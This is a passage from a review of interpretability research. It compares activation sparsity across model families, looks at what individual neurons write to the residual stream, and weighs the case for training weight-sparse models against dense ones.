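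|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The lower figure is close to the 1 in 4 activations that Gao and colleagues allow in their sparse models, so activation sparsity may not distinguish those models from dense ones.

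Goodfire's model also looks less sparse under other ways of counting. It has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. It is unknown whether this is true of Goodfire's model. The study doesn't label any neurons, so it doesn't test whether 90 per cent of poles have one job. It does show that fully explaining one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clear each of them is.

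testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures. The post also recalls that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations that haven't come up yet. A description that works on ordinary text may not work there.

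### What a neuron writes

A neuron may seem polysemantic because researchers look only at what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what neurons add to the residual stream. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on two unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

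In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is weaker than monosemanticity, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts. A single output also doesn't guarantee a single concept, since the word "John" can refer to a program or a saint.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. A neuron with a meaningless label would be unlikely to do either, so these results support some of the labels, but only those of the chosen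 neurons.

### Consequences for weight sparsity

If most neurons in large dense models each have one function, there is less reason to train weight-sparse models, because getting neurons that match concepts would hardly justify the extra computation. The sparse experiments may also overstate the benefit of sparsity, because their dense comparison models were small and Cammarata reports that larger models learn narrower neurons.

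But these findings cover only MLP neurons, and the sparse circuits consist mostly of other parts. Of the 17 main components in the three circuits that Gao and colleagues read by hand, 2 are neurons and 15 are attention channels or residual channels. A dense model's residual stream has no preferred axes, and much the same is true of its queries, keys and values. Weight sparsity would therefore still help make these channels readable and keep connections few enough to trace. If dense neurons are already clear, these would be its main benefits, and counting readable neurons would be a poor way to measure its value.

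If Nanda is right that the standard is too loose, the original case for weight sparsity is stronger. But Gao and colleagues also judged their sparse models' nodes by eye, and a stricter definition of "one meaning" would lower the numbers for both kinds of model. The value of sparsity depends on the difference between a sparse and a dense model under the same definition. Nobody has yet applied Goodfire's audit to one of OpenAI's sparse models and a dense model with the same loss and training text.

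If bridges can transfer whole circuits, a sparse model could be worth training as a readable version of a dense model that people use, even if the dense model's neurons are already fairly clear. If bridges can transfer only single directions, methods that need less compute, such as trained probes, might work as well. And if sparse factors fitted after training have units that match concepts, researchers could get readable connections from an existing model with a small amount of text, and would have little reason to train a sparse model from scratch.
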